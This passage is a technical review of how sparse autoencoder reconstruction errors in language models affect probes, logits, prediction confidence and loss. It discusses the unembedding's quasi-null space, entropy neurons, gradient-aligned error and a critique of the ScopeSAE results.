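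For DINOv2, the latents helped on every set of images except the artworks, where accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.3%. For CLIP, they helped on three sets and hurt on two. As with harmful intent, good results on familiar data did not guarantee good results on different data. However, these classifiers used the latents, so the drop could come from how the classifier weighted them rather than from information missing in x̂.

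*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) also trained probes on the original features and SAE latents of DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP (a model trained on images and captions). Nearly all accuracies were above 90% for DINOv3 and BLIP, and most were above 85% for CLIP. These concepts are easy to detect, so a loss of information in the SAE latents would be hard to see in the accuracies.

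Among these image studies, only *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* used reconstructions, though its defect detector is not a linear probe. The detector's AUROC fell only slightly on reconstructions, from 0.872 to 0.837, but it reached 0.870 when the input was only the error vector, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The error vector was therefore almost as useful for finding defects as the whole activation, and more useful than the reconstruction.

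The reconstruction x̂ and the error vector e can both contain the same information about a concept, so a high score for a probe retrained on x̂ doesn't mean that e contains little about it. Training another probe on e would reveal this overlap with little extra work.

### Supervised dictionaries

One standard for judging a reconstruction is a probe on the original activations, but that probe has no sparsity constraint. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), which appeared before most of the probing studies, proposed a closer comparison with a *supervised dictionary*. This also reconstructs activations from a few directions, but takes those directions from human labels. If the supervised dictionary does well on a task and the SAE does not, sparsity alone can't explain the SAE's poor result.

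Their task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where GPT-2 should predict "Mary". The labels were the two names and the order in which they appear. Earlier research had identified the parts of GPT-2 that perform this task, so Makelov and colleagues could test the activations that matter for it. They measured performance by how much more likely GPT-2 was to predict the correct name than the wrong one.

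They used two tests of the reconstruction as a whole. One replaces the activation with x̂ and measures how much performance drops, like a splice cost for a single task. The other removes what x̂ contributes and keeps the error, by replacing the activation with

average of x̂ + (x − x̂)

If the model still performs well when the error vector e replaces the activation, e contains enough information for the task. This test is similar to training a probe on e, but it measures the model's own behavior. The researchers compared the drop in performance with the drop caused by replacing the activation with its average, which removes everything that varies from prompt to prompt. Unlike a retrained probe, the model can't adjust its weights to the changed activations, so its performance can also drop when information has moved to directions the later layers don't use.

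The supervised dictionaries did very well on both tests. The SAEs found interpretable features for the task, but changing them controlled the model's answers less well than changing the supervised features. Makelov and colleagues also describe *feature occlusion*, in which an SAE learns the larger of two relevant attributes and largely fails to learn the other, even when they differ only slightly in size. They reproduced the effect in toy models. An SAE can therefore lack latents for a concept whose variance is not extremely small, if a slightly stronger concept is present in the same activations.

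Supervised dictionaries require labels for everything that matters in a task, which is feasible for sentences with two names but hardly for harmful intent. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that future probing studies use models trained on board games, where the true features are known. The state of every square gives a complete set of labels, so a researcher could train a separate probe for each square on each of x, x̂ and e, and test all of them on unusual positions.

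## Vocabulary directions and the directions the unembedding nearly ignores

A researcher can retrain a probe on reconstructions, but the unembedding, the language model's last readout, stays fixed. No later layer can correct an error in the last activation, so we can calculate exactly how the error changes the model's predictions.

### From an error vector to a change in the odds

The model first normalizes the last activation. In many current models, it divides x by r, the root mean square of its entries, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. We can fold these weights into the rows of the unembedding. If w_t is the resulting row for token t, the token's logit is

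ℓ_t = w_t·x ÷ r

If we splice in an SAE at the last layer, the model divides the reconstruction x̂ by its own root mean square, r̂. The error that reaches the unembedding is the difference between the two normalized vectors, and each token's logit is off by the dot product of its row with that difference:

ẽ = x ÷ r − x̂ ÷ r̂

ℓ_t − ℓ̂_t = w_t·ẽ

Some models add a step after the unembedding, in which case the formula gives the error before that step. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) excluded two Gemma 4 models from a comparison because those models pass the logits through a function that limits their size.

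The model converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is therefore exp(ℓ_A − ℓ_B), and adding 5 to every logit would change nothing. Only errors in the differences between logits matter:

(ℓ_A − ℓ_B) − (ℓ̂_A − ℓ̂_B) = (w_A − w_B)·ẽ

If w_A − w_B has length 1.5 and ẽ has a component of 0.4 along it, the gap between the logits of A and B is off by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and the odds are off by a factor of exp(0.6), or about 1.8. If the original activation makes A and B equally likely, the reconstruction makes B about 1.8 times as likely as A.

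The same error of 0.6 would make no practical difference if one token were far ahead. For example, when He and colleagues decoded an activation of Qwen3.5-2B on the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", "bug" scored 20.37 higher than "insect". For small errors, the change in the whole prediction, measured as a KL divergence, is about half the variance of the logit errors, with each token weighted by its probability, so errors on very unlikely tokens hardly affect it.

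The directional FVU along w_A − w_B, computed on normalized activations, measures the error in the logit gap between tokens A and B relative to how much that gap varies. But how much the odds change depends on the error's absolute size. At a directional FVU of 0.04, the typical error is 0.6 if the gap has a standard deviation of 3, and 2 if it has a standard deviation of 10. An error of 2 changes the odds by a factor of 7.4.

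### Singular directions of the unembedding

The *singular value decomposition* of the unembedding shows how strongly each direction affects the logits as a whole. It gives a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on in activation space, each with a singular value σᵢ. Moving the normalized activation by one unit along vᵢ changes the list of all logits by a vector of length σᵢ. The squared logit errors therefore add up to

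Σ (w_t·ẽ)² = Σ σᵢ²(vᵢ·ẽ)²

where the first sum runs over tokens and the second over singular directions. The squared error ‖ẽ‖² is the same sum without the factors σᵢ². An error of 10 along a direction with a singular value of 1 adds 100 to both sums. An error of 1 along a direction with a singular value of 100 adds only 1 to the squared error but 10,000 to the squared logit errors.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that GPT-2 Small's unembedding singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768. They call the remaining dozen directions an effective null space, also known as a *quasi-null space*. Even a large change along these directions hardly affects any logit directly.

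*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) is the original study of this part of activation space. It uses the Llama 2 models and calls the last 5% of the singular directions "dark". This definition is looser because the singular values of the 13-billion-parameter model fall off only at the very end.

These directions can account for most of an activation's length. In that model, a feed-forward block near the start adds a very large vector to the first token's activation, almost all of it in the dark subspace, and the last few layers remove it. Between those layers, the first token serves as an *attention sink*. An attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention over the text, and it puts most of that attention on the first token when no other token is relevant.

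This vector looks like the massive activation that puts so much of the variance on PC1. If it is, PC1 in those layers lies almost entirely among directions that the unembedding nearly ignores, and most of the variance an SAE explains there has little direct effect on the vocabulary. The dark part is smaller for ordinary tokens. Its average length stayed below 0.75 times that of the rest of the activation, or at most about 36% of the activation's squared length.

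### How the model uses these directions to set its confidence

A component in the quasi-null space barely changes w_t·x, but it makes x longer and so increases r. Dividing by a larger r shrinks all the logits towards zero, which makes the prediction less confident without changing the ranking of the tokens.

Suppose the activation has a component of length 3 orthogonal to the unembedding's null space and a component of length 4 within it, so its total length is 5. To keep the numbers simple, assume that the model divides the activation by its length and that the gap between tokens A and B is 6 before the division. The table shows the effects of several possible errors.

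| Change to the activation | Squared error | Divided by | Logit gap | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Null component deleted | 16 | 3 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Null component deleted, divisor frozen | 16 | 5 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Null component halved | 4 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Readable component halved | 2.25 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Both components halved | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

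Halving both components has no effect, because the normalization reverses any shrinkage that is the same in every direction. But the model becomes overconfident if an SAE shrinks the null space more than the readable directions, and underconfident if it shrinks the readable directions more.

Stolfo and colleagues showed that trained models use this mechanism. They studied *entropy neurons*, units in the last feed-forward block that have large output weights but write almost entirely into the null space. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the tokens, so a less confident prediction has higher entropy. The researchers fixed each neuron at its average activity and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated the test with the divisor frozen at its original value, as in the third row of the table. Freezing the divisor substantially reduced the change in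 loss for the six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction of its original size, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

When GPT-2 Small reads a passage for the second time, it can predict each word with great certainty. Holding one entropy neuron at its average activity from the first reading reduced the entropy of these predictions by up to 70%, making the model even more confident. The neuron seems to limit the model's confidence, which slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong.

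*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares GPT-2 Medium with a control version retrained to work without normalization. Removing the three strongest of these neurons from the original model lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without normalization, neither changed. Since the original model's loss barely changed, splicing in an SAE's reconstruction may also barely raise the loss, even if the SAE loses the information that these neurons write.

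### SAE latents for the quasi-null space

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They focused on *dense* latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and which some researchers had suspected were training artifacts.

They tested this suspicion by training an SAE, removing the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and training a second SAE on what was left. The second SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by the same number of sparse latents did not have this effect. The density therefore comes from the activations, which vary along some directions on a large share of tokens. Dense latents also often form pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, because a latent's activity can't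 be negative and an SAE needs two latents to represent both positive and negative values along one direction.

Sun and colleagues looked for latents aligned with the quasi-null space by measuring the share of each latent's encoder vector that lies along the last ten singular directions of the unembedding. This share was below their threshold of 0.2 for 99.6% of latents. Of the rest, 75% were dense, and these made up 40% of all dense latents in the SAE.

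The percentages imply that about 65 latents are above the threshold and that about 50 of these are dense. Each dense latent is active on at least a tenth of the tokens, so an average token activates at least five SAE latents whose directions have almost no direct effect on the logits.

This estimate depends on a fairly generous threshold. A latent can count as aligned with the null space when only 0.2 of its vector's length, or 4% of its squared length, lies there. The threshold is still far above chance, because a random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have about 0.07 of its length there. The measurement also uses the encoder vectors, not the decoder directions that make up the reconstruction.

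Sun and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions to set its confidence. They took the latents with a share above 0.3, one from each opposite pair, and replaced the activation's component along each decoder direction with a constant. On 10,000 tokens of web text, this changed the entropy of the model's predictions much more for some of these latents than for 50 randomly chosen ones. Latent 14325 had by far the largest effect, and the combined activity of this latent and its opposite closely tracked prediction entropy.

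Freezing the divisor made the change in entropy much smaller, so the direction affects confidence mostly through the normalization, as the entropy neurons do. Some of the other null-space latents barely affected entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these latents may carry a different signal, such as the one for attention sinks.

These tests changed the activation itself, so they show what the model uses but don't measure how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activation. The large number of latents suggests that the SAE uses considerable capacity for these ten directions, but the paper doesn't report directional FVU for any of them.

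### Latents for the first letter of the next word

The same SAE also has latents with a strong direct effect on the logits. Sun and colleagues multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the unembedding and listed the 100 tokens whose logits the latent raises most and the 100 whose logits it lowers most. For 114 latents, which they call *alphabet latents*, at least 90% of the tokens in one of these lists start with the same letter.

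Of the 114 alphabet latents, 21 were dense, making up 20% of the SAE's dense latents. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it promotes most start with R. Others are narrower, such as one that promotes tokens starting with "Br" and is active on only 0.6% of tokens. Alphabet latents were dense only at the last layer, where the activation has to determine the next token.

Because of these latents, an SAE's logit errors are unlikely to be independent across tokens. If an overactive R latent adds 0.6 to the logit of every token that starts with R, "Rome" becomes 1.8 times as likely relative to "Paris" but no more likely relative to "Rio". Someone who checked only the difference between the "Rome" and "Rio" logits would miss the error.

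### Losing the same directions in earlier layers

At the last layer, the null space can affect predictions only through the divisor. In earlier layers, attention heads and feed-forward blocks can read these directions with their own weights, so losing them could do other damage.

Cancedda looked for such damage by swapping the dark parts of activations between texts. Swapping them at every token except the first did not cause the jump in loss that removing them at the first token caused. Cancedda concluded that the dark subspace mainly serves to maintain the attention sink.

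Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, also left the first token alone but tested a specific ability. They gave models passages containing a false statement and measured how often the model preferred the passage's answer to the one it learned in training. They also asked factual questions without a passage. Then, in layers 20–23, they shuffled the dark parts of the activations among the tokens of each text. As a control, they shuffled components from the middle of the unembedding's spectrum, using enough of them to raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount.

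| Model | Test | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Answer from the passage | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fact about a city | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer from the passage | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fact about a city | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Qwen, shuffling 205 of 4,096 directions removed most of the preference for the passage and hardly affected factual recall. Llama showed a similar but weaker effect. These findings are compatible with Cancedda's, because average loss on ordinary text changed little in both studies. A model can lose much of its ability to use a passage without a large rise in average loss, so splice cost might not reveal this loss of ability.

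An SAE might shrink these components, but it wouldn't shuffle them. Kuleshova and colleagues tested something similar by scaling the dark part down and the rest up, and both models relied less on the passage. The control gave a less clear result here. Shrinking the middle directions made Llama rely more on the passage, probably because this increases the relative weight of the dark directions. Nobody has yet run these tests with SAE reconstructions.

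### What squared error pays for

Squared error gives equal weight to errors along the first and last singular directions of the unembedding. For a researcher who wants to explain why a model chose one word over another, this wastes some of the limited number of latents that can be active on a token. In Gemma's last layer, an average token activates five or more null-space latents, which could otherwise represent directions that separate likely words.

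Training the SAE on the direct logit error, weighting each singular direction by σᵢ², could remedy this but would barely penalize errors in the null space. In the example above, the SAE would delete the component of 4 without increasing its loss, and splicing the reconstruction into the model would raise the odds from 3.3 to 7.4.

Training on ẽ, which includes the reconstruction's own divisor, would penalize this mistake. In the last layer, one could more simply copy r from the original activation, much as Delisle and Tan copy the coefficient of PC1, because the null space affects the output almost only through r. This would preserve the model's confidence with a single number per token, but it wouldn't explain how the model computes it. It also wouldn't work in earlier layers, where the direction of a null-space component matters as well as its length. In those layers, the gradient of the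 prediction is a better guide to which errors matter than the unembedding alone.

### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have published the error of SAE reconstructions along individual unembedding vectors. *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest. It checks whether an activation and its reconstruction give the same top token when multiplied by the unembedding. This gives one overall score per layer, so it can't show which tokens the SAE reconstructs badly. It also can't detect a loss of confidence information, because rescaling all the logits leaves the top token unchanged.

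*SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, a LessWrong post, compares SAE errors with random errors of the same length in GPT-2 Small. Replacing the residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as adding a random error did, measured by KL divergence. This figure is also a total over the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't show which tokens' probabilities changed.

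Examining the latents doesn't settle the question either, because most do not correspond to single tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared the decoder directions of standard GPT-2 SAEs with the model's token vectors, which GPT-2 uses for both input and output. The cosine similarity with the nearest token vector was mostly 0.1–0.2, compared with about 0.16 for a random direction if the token vectors were spread evenly. The error in one token's logit is therefore likely to combine small errors from many latents.

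Two recent studies have measured the errors that come from compressing the rows of the unembedding, rather than the activations, with a sparse dictionary. He et al. checked 8,009 differences between logits in six models. The median relative error was 10%, and the token with the higher logit stayed ahead in 93% of cases. In Gemma-4-E2B, however, the rebuilt unembedding captured most of the variance in the rows but gave the same top token as the original on only 33% of activations.

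*Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that a small dictionary for Pythia-160M preserved the pattern of the logits but not their scale. The loss rose by 3.76 nats per token, which is equivalent to dividing the probability of the correct token by about 43. These errors are in w_t, not x, so they don't measure how well SAEs preserve vocabulary directions. But they show that a dictionary can damage the order of the tokens or the model's confidence even when the variance explained looks good.

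The corresponding measurement for SAEs would need only the two matrices used for any directional FVU, computed here from ẽ and the normalized activations. Applying them to w_t − w̄, where w̄ is the average row, gives the mean squared error and directional FVU for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens relative to the average token. The same matrices give the directional FVU along every singular direction, including the last dozen.

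These averages include many positions where a token has almost no chance of coming next. A second measurement should therefore take the model's ten most likely tokens at each position and record the errors in the gaps between their logits. Repeating it with the divisor frozen would separate direct errors from changes in confidence. Comparing token pairs that share a first letter with pairs that don't would show how much of the error comes from alphabet latents.

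Rare tokens are likely to do worst, for the same reason that SAEs often lack latents for rare concepts.

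## Error along and across the gradient of the prediction

The unembedding is a poor guide to which errors matter in a middle layer, because later layers process the activation before it reaches the unembedding. A feed-forward block might respond to a direction that has no component along any vocabulary row by adding the row for "Paris" to the residual stream. Another block might cancel a component along that row before it reaches the output. The gradient of the next-token loss accounts for both effects.

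### The first-order formula

The next-token loss L is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Its gradient g with respect to an activation x gives the rate at which the loss rises as each entry of x increases, with the effect of all later layers included. For a small error,

L(x̂) − L(x) ≈ −g·e

The sign is negative because replacing x with x̂ subtracts e. If g has length 0.5, e has length 20 and the cosine between them is 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.1. The part of e perpendicular to g does not appear in the formula.

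At the last layer, the gradient with respect to the normalized activation is

g = Σ pₜwₜ − w_y

where pₜ is the probability of token t, wₜ is its unembedding row and y is the token that comes next. If A and B are the only possible tokens, both equally likely, and A comes next, then g is half of w_B − w_A, which is the direction that sets the odds between them. For an earlier layer, we multiply the last-layer gradient by the transpose of a matrix J that describes how small changes in x change the final activation. J depends on the text, so a direction can matter a great deal on one token and hardly at all on the next.

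The formula fails for large errors because the gradient changes between x and x̂. The next term in the expansion is ½eᵀHe, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. An error perpendicular to the gradient can change the loss through this term.

Curvature matters even more once we average over many tokens. Probabilities sum to 1, so no change to an activation can make every possible next token more likely. In symbols, Σ pₜ∇log pₜ = ∇Σ pₜ = 0, which means that the gradients average to zero over next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. An SAE rebuilds x without knowing the next token. If the model's predictions were exactly right, g·e would therefore average to zero as well, and the average rise in loss would equal the KL divergence between the original and the changed predictions, which is never negative. For small errors,

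KL ≈ ½ E[(g·e)²]

where the average is over next tokens drawn from the model's predictions. The cost of an error thus depends on its squared components along the gradients of all the likely next tokens.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moved activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small by increasing distances along fixed directions. The KL divergence typically stayed on a low plateau and then rose roughly linearly, whereas this approximation predicts a rise with the square of the distance. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that such plateaus surround real activations but not synthetic ones built from SAE latents. A gradient computed at x may therefore be of little use for predicting the model's behavior near x̂.

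### Errors of equal length

Interest in the direction of SAE errors began in 2024, when Wes Gurnee found that these errors change GPT-2 Small's predictions more than random errors of the same length do, which means that length alone does not determine an error's effect.

Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, so most of their length lay along directions in which real activations hardly vary. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison with a more realistic baseline, the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. At layer 6, these errors disturbed the predictions about as much as SAE errors did, but the match varied considerably at other layers. The direction of an error therefore matters, since evenly spread errors of the same length do less damage, but SAE errors are not unusually harmful compared with other errors along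 directions in which activations vary.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of the activation, by minimizing the KL divergence between the original predictions and those made with the reconstruction. They trained another kind of SAE to preserve the activations in later layers as well. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that increase the model's loss by similar amounts when their reconstructions replace the original activations. Its last column gives the average length of the reconstruction relative to the original, excluding the first token.

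| Training target | L0 | Splice cost | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69.4 | 0.145 | 92% |
| Output | 27.5 | 0.144 | 31% |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 | 56% |

The output-trained SAEs needed at most about half as many active latents, but they reconstructed the activations much worse. Some of this error is harmless shrinkage, because the later layers normalize their input, but the reconstructions' direction was also clearly less accurate. The comparison isn't quite even, since an SAE with fewer active latents would reconstruct worse anyway.

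At layer 10, PC1 is almost exactly the direction of the first token's massive activation. On all other tokens, the original and reconstructed components along PC1 had a correlation of only 0.26 for the SAE trained on the output and later activations. Yet when Braun and colleagues replaced this component with its value from an unrelated text, the KL divergence was just 0.01, the lowest of the top 30 components. The standard SAE reconstructed PC1 much better. It had a cluster of 593 latents pointing away from PC1, compared with two in the other SAE, but most of that capacity did little to improve the model's predictions.

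The output-trained SAEs may also be fragile. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the error vectors of these SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. Training on the output seems to push the error into directions that have little effect on the model's output until the error exceeds a certain length. The SAE trained on the output alone also reconstructed later-layer activations poorly, so the model may have reached similar predictions through different computations.

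SAEs can get most of the benefit of training on the model's output without doing so from the start. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs normally, then added the KL divergence to the SAE's training loss for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the increase in the model's loss from splicing in the SAE by 20–50%. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of that reduction, which suggests that a low-dimensional part of the error causes much of the damage. Scores rose on some SAEBench tests and fell on others.

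In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) argue that standard SAEs neglect features with small activations but a strong influence on the output. Their SAE therefore uses the gradient to choose which latents are active. At the same sparsity, its reconstructions preserved the model's performance better than those of standard SAEs.

### How ScopeSAE splits the error

Unlike these studies, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, separated the error along the gradient from the rest, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, they computed −g·x for the activation at each layer from 3 to 11. This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if that activation were set to zero. They chose the layer with the highest score for each token and trained a single TopK SAE, with 64 active latents, on the chosen activations. At test time, the reconstruction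 replaced the original activation only at the chosen layer.

Zeng and colleagues call the set of chosen activations a "prediction-relevant subspace". Their method selects layers rather than directions, so the set is not a subspace in the usual sense. Within each chosen activation, the training loss still weights errors in every direction equally.

They then split each error vector into two parts:

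e_∥ = (g·e)g ÷ ‖g‖²

e_⊥ = e − e_∥

and added each part back to the reconstruction. The last row of the table is the original activation. Its loss follows from the paper's separate result that the reconstruction lowers the loss by 0.197, if both results come from the same test text.

| Activation used | Loss | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 3.778 | – |
| Reconstruction + parallel part | 3.667 | −0.111 |
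| Reconstruction + perpendicular part | 4.108 | +0.330 |
| Reconstruction + both parts | 3.975 | +0.197 |

The average absolute cosine between the error and the gradient was 0.0103, so the parallel part has about 1% of the error's length and on the order of 0.01% of its squared length. Restoring this part would barely change any measure of total reconstruction error, but it lowers the loss by 0.111, which multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.12.

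The gradient depends on the actual next token, which is not available to an SAE. To preserve this part of the activation, an SAE would have to preserve the activation along the gradients for all the likely next tokens. Zeng and colleagues tried a version of this by adding the gradients for the most probable tokens to the split. When they used four directions instead of one, restoring the parallel part lowered the loss by 0.128.

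### Does removing the perpendicular part help?

Zeng and colleagues claim that the reconstruction predicts better than the original activation because the SAE removes the perpendicular part of the error. Their evidence is a rise of 0.330 when they add that part back. The rise grows steadily with the fraction they restore.

This experiment can't support the claim by itself. The perpendicular part makes up nearly the whole error, so adding it back almost restores the original activation. The loss has to rise, because it is 0.197 higher for the original than for the reconstruction. If the error were split along a random direction instead, adding back the large part would also raise the loss by about 0.2, and adding back the small part would barely change it. The paper reports no such control. Only the gap between 4.108 and 3.975 is specific to the gradient, and it again comes from the small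 parallel part.

The part of the error perpendicular to the gradient has no first-order effect on the prediction that defines the gradient. The change of 0.330 must therefore come from curvature or from effects on later tokens, whose attention heads also use the changed activation. The errors are large enough for curvature to matter, since their squared length is about 24% of the normalized activation's.

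A reconstruction can lower the average loss only if the original predictions were not exactly right. Zeng and colleagues report a KL divergence of 495, which appears to be a sum over the 512 tokens of each text, or about 0.97 per token. If the original predictions had been exactly right, the loss would have risen by 0.97. It fell by 0.197, so they must have been far from right on this text. The implied original loss of 3.98 is high. GPT-2 Small, a much smaller and older model, had a loss of 3.14 on web text in Braun and colleagues' experiments, although the two models divide text into different tokens.

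All four models in the paper are instruction-tuned, and the test text comes from the web. Fine-tuning for chat may have made their probabilities a poor fit for such text, so an intervention that happens to correct the model's confidence would lower the loss. The results by token are consistent with this explanation. The reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.438 on tokens where the model's top prediction was right and raised it by 0.144 where it was wrong. Multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 would also lower the loss on the first group and tend to raise it on the second.

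The reconstruction's component along the gradient was also typically 28% larger than the original's, while its perpendicular component was 13% smaller. This could well make the model more confident. But it seems inconsistent with the first experiment, where restoring the parallel component lowered the loss even though it should undo the overshoot. The 28% is a median over all nine layers, not just the chosen ones, which might explain the mismatch.

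Zeng and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the gain came from using the next token to choose the layer, which could leak information about that token. When they used the model's own top guess instead, the loss fell by 0.206, slightly more than before. They also applied the same selection rule to SAEs trained separately for each layer, and the loss rose by 0.081, so the rule alone doesn't produce the gain.

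Another test, which fine-tuned the decoder to match the original predictions, is less informative. The fine-tuning turned the gain of 0.20 into a rise of 0.07, and the paper concludes that the gain depends on how the decoder's directions align with the prediction. But any training that pulls the predictions back to the original ones must shrink a gain over the original, whatever caused it.

Three further controls would settle most of this. Running the method on base models, and comparing it with a single rescaling of the logits, would show how much of the gain comes from correcting confidence. Training the SAE on a randomly chosen layer for each token would show whether the gradient matters or mixing layers is enough.

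### Lower explained variance, better predictions

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) report a less contentious case in which reconstruction is worse but predictions are better. Because much of a later layer's activation is carried over from earlier layers, they fit a linear map with an offset from one selected layer to the next, and train the later SAE only on what this map can't predict. To rebuild the full activation, they apply the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the later SAE's output.

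In Pythia-1.4B, with four layers selected, the variance explained was 78.0–86.4%, compared with 82.3–90.2% for standard SAEs. But when Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at all four layers with reconstructions of the originals, the loss was lower than with standard SAEs at every sparsity. With 320 active latents, the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model.

When each SAE instead received activations already altered by the earlier replacements, standard SAEs did better with few active latents, and the new method did better with 160 and 320. In Gemma-2-9B, tested only with 160 active latents, loss in this setup rose by 0.74–1.09 with the new method and 1.59–2.37 with standard SAEs.

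Poduval and colleagues conclude that their SAEs use less capacity for information that the model passes along and more for directions that the next layers use, but they didn't measure the error along any of those directions. The lower loss may also be partly because the reconstruction of the fourth layer uses latents from all four SAEs, so it has up to four times as many active latents as a standard reconstruction. However, the additional latents make the lower explained variance even more surprising.

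Also, if the first test replaces activations at every token, the layers after the last replaced one receive only that layer's reconstruction. The test then in effect measures how much splicing at that single layer degrades the model's output, so the relevant comparison is with the explained variance at that layer alone.

### Errors that cost the same for their size

One result seems to contradict this, suggesting that an error's effect on performance depends on its size rather than its direction. Engels and colleagues used their linear map to split the error of Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into a predictable part and a remainder. They added each part back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part recovered roughly as much as its size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more for the predictable part.

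The two findings are compatible because Engels and colleagues split the error by predictability rather than by its effect on the output. Both parts are long vectors that probably spread over many directions. If each has the same small share of its squared length along the directions the model is sensitive to, both will degrade the model's predictions equally for their size.

A made-up example shows how the results can fit together. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions and the loss responds to only three of them, rising by 0.1 for each unit of squared error in those three.

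| Error | Squared length | Squared length in the three dimensions | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 100 | 1 | 0.10 |
| – linearly predictable part | 60 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| – remainder | 40 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| – part in the three dimensions | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| – part outside them | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly spread random error | 100 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Output-trained SAE | 300 | 1 | 0.10 |

The SAE's error does 3.3 times as much damage to the prediction as a random error of the same length, as in Gurnee's comparison. The output-trained SAE has three times the squared error but does the same damage, as in Braun and colleagues' results. The linear part of the error and the remainder each do 0.001 of damage per unit of squared length, as Engels and colleagues found, even though 1% of the error causes all the damage.

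ScopeSAE's measurements fit this account less well. Its errors were less aligned with the gradient than random vectors would be, with an average absolute cosine of 0.0103 against 0.0176. By the small-error formula, they should disturb the predictions only about a third as much as random errors of the same length. Gurnee found that the errors of standard SAEs disturb predictions more than random errors do. The two studies used different models and SAEs, and the errors may be too large for the formula to hold.

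Running all these comparisons on one model would resolve the conflict. For each token, a researcher would draw several next tokens from the model's own predictions, compute their gradients and average (g·e)². They would do this for the errors of a standard SAE and an output-trained SAE, for the two parts that Engels and colleagues separated, and for random errors of matching length. If the average divided by the error's squared length is the same for the two parts but higher for the standard SAE than for the output-trained one, the example above is roughly right. Repeating the test with every error shrunk to a tenth of its length would show whether any remaining disagreement comes from curvature.
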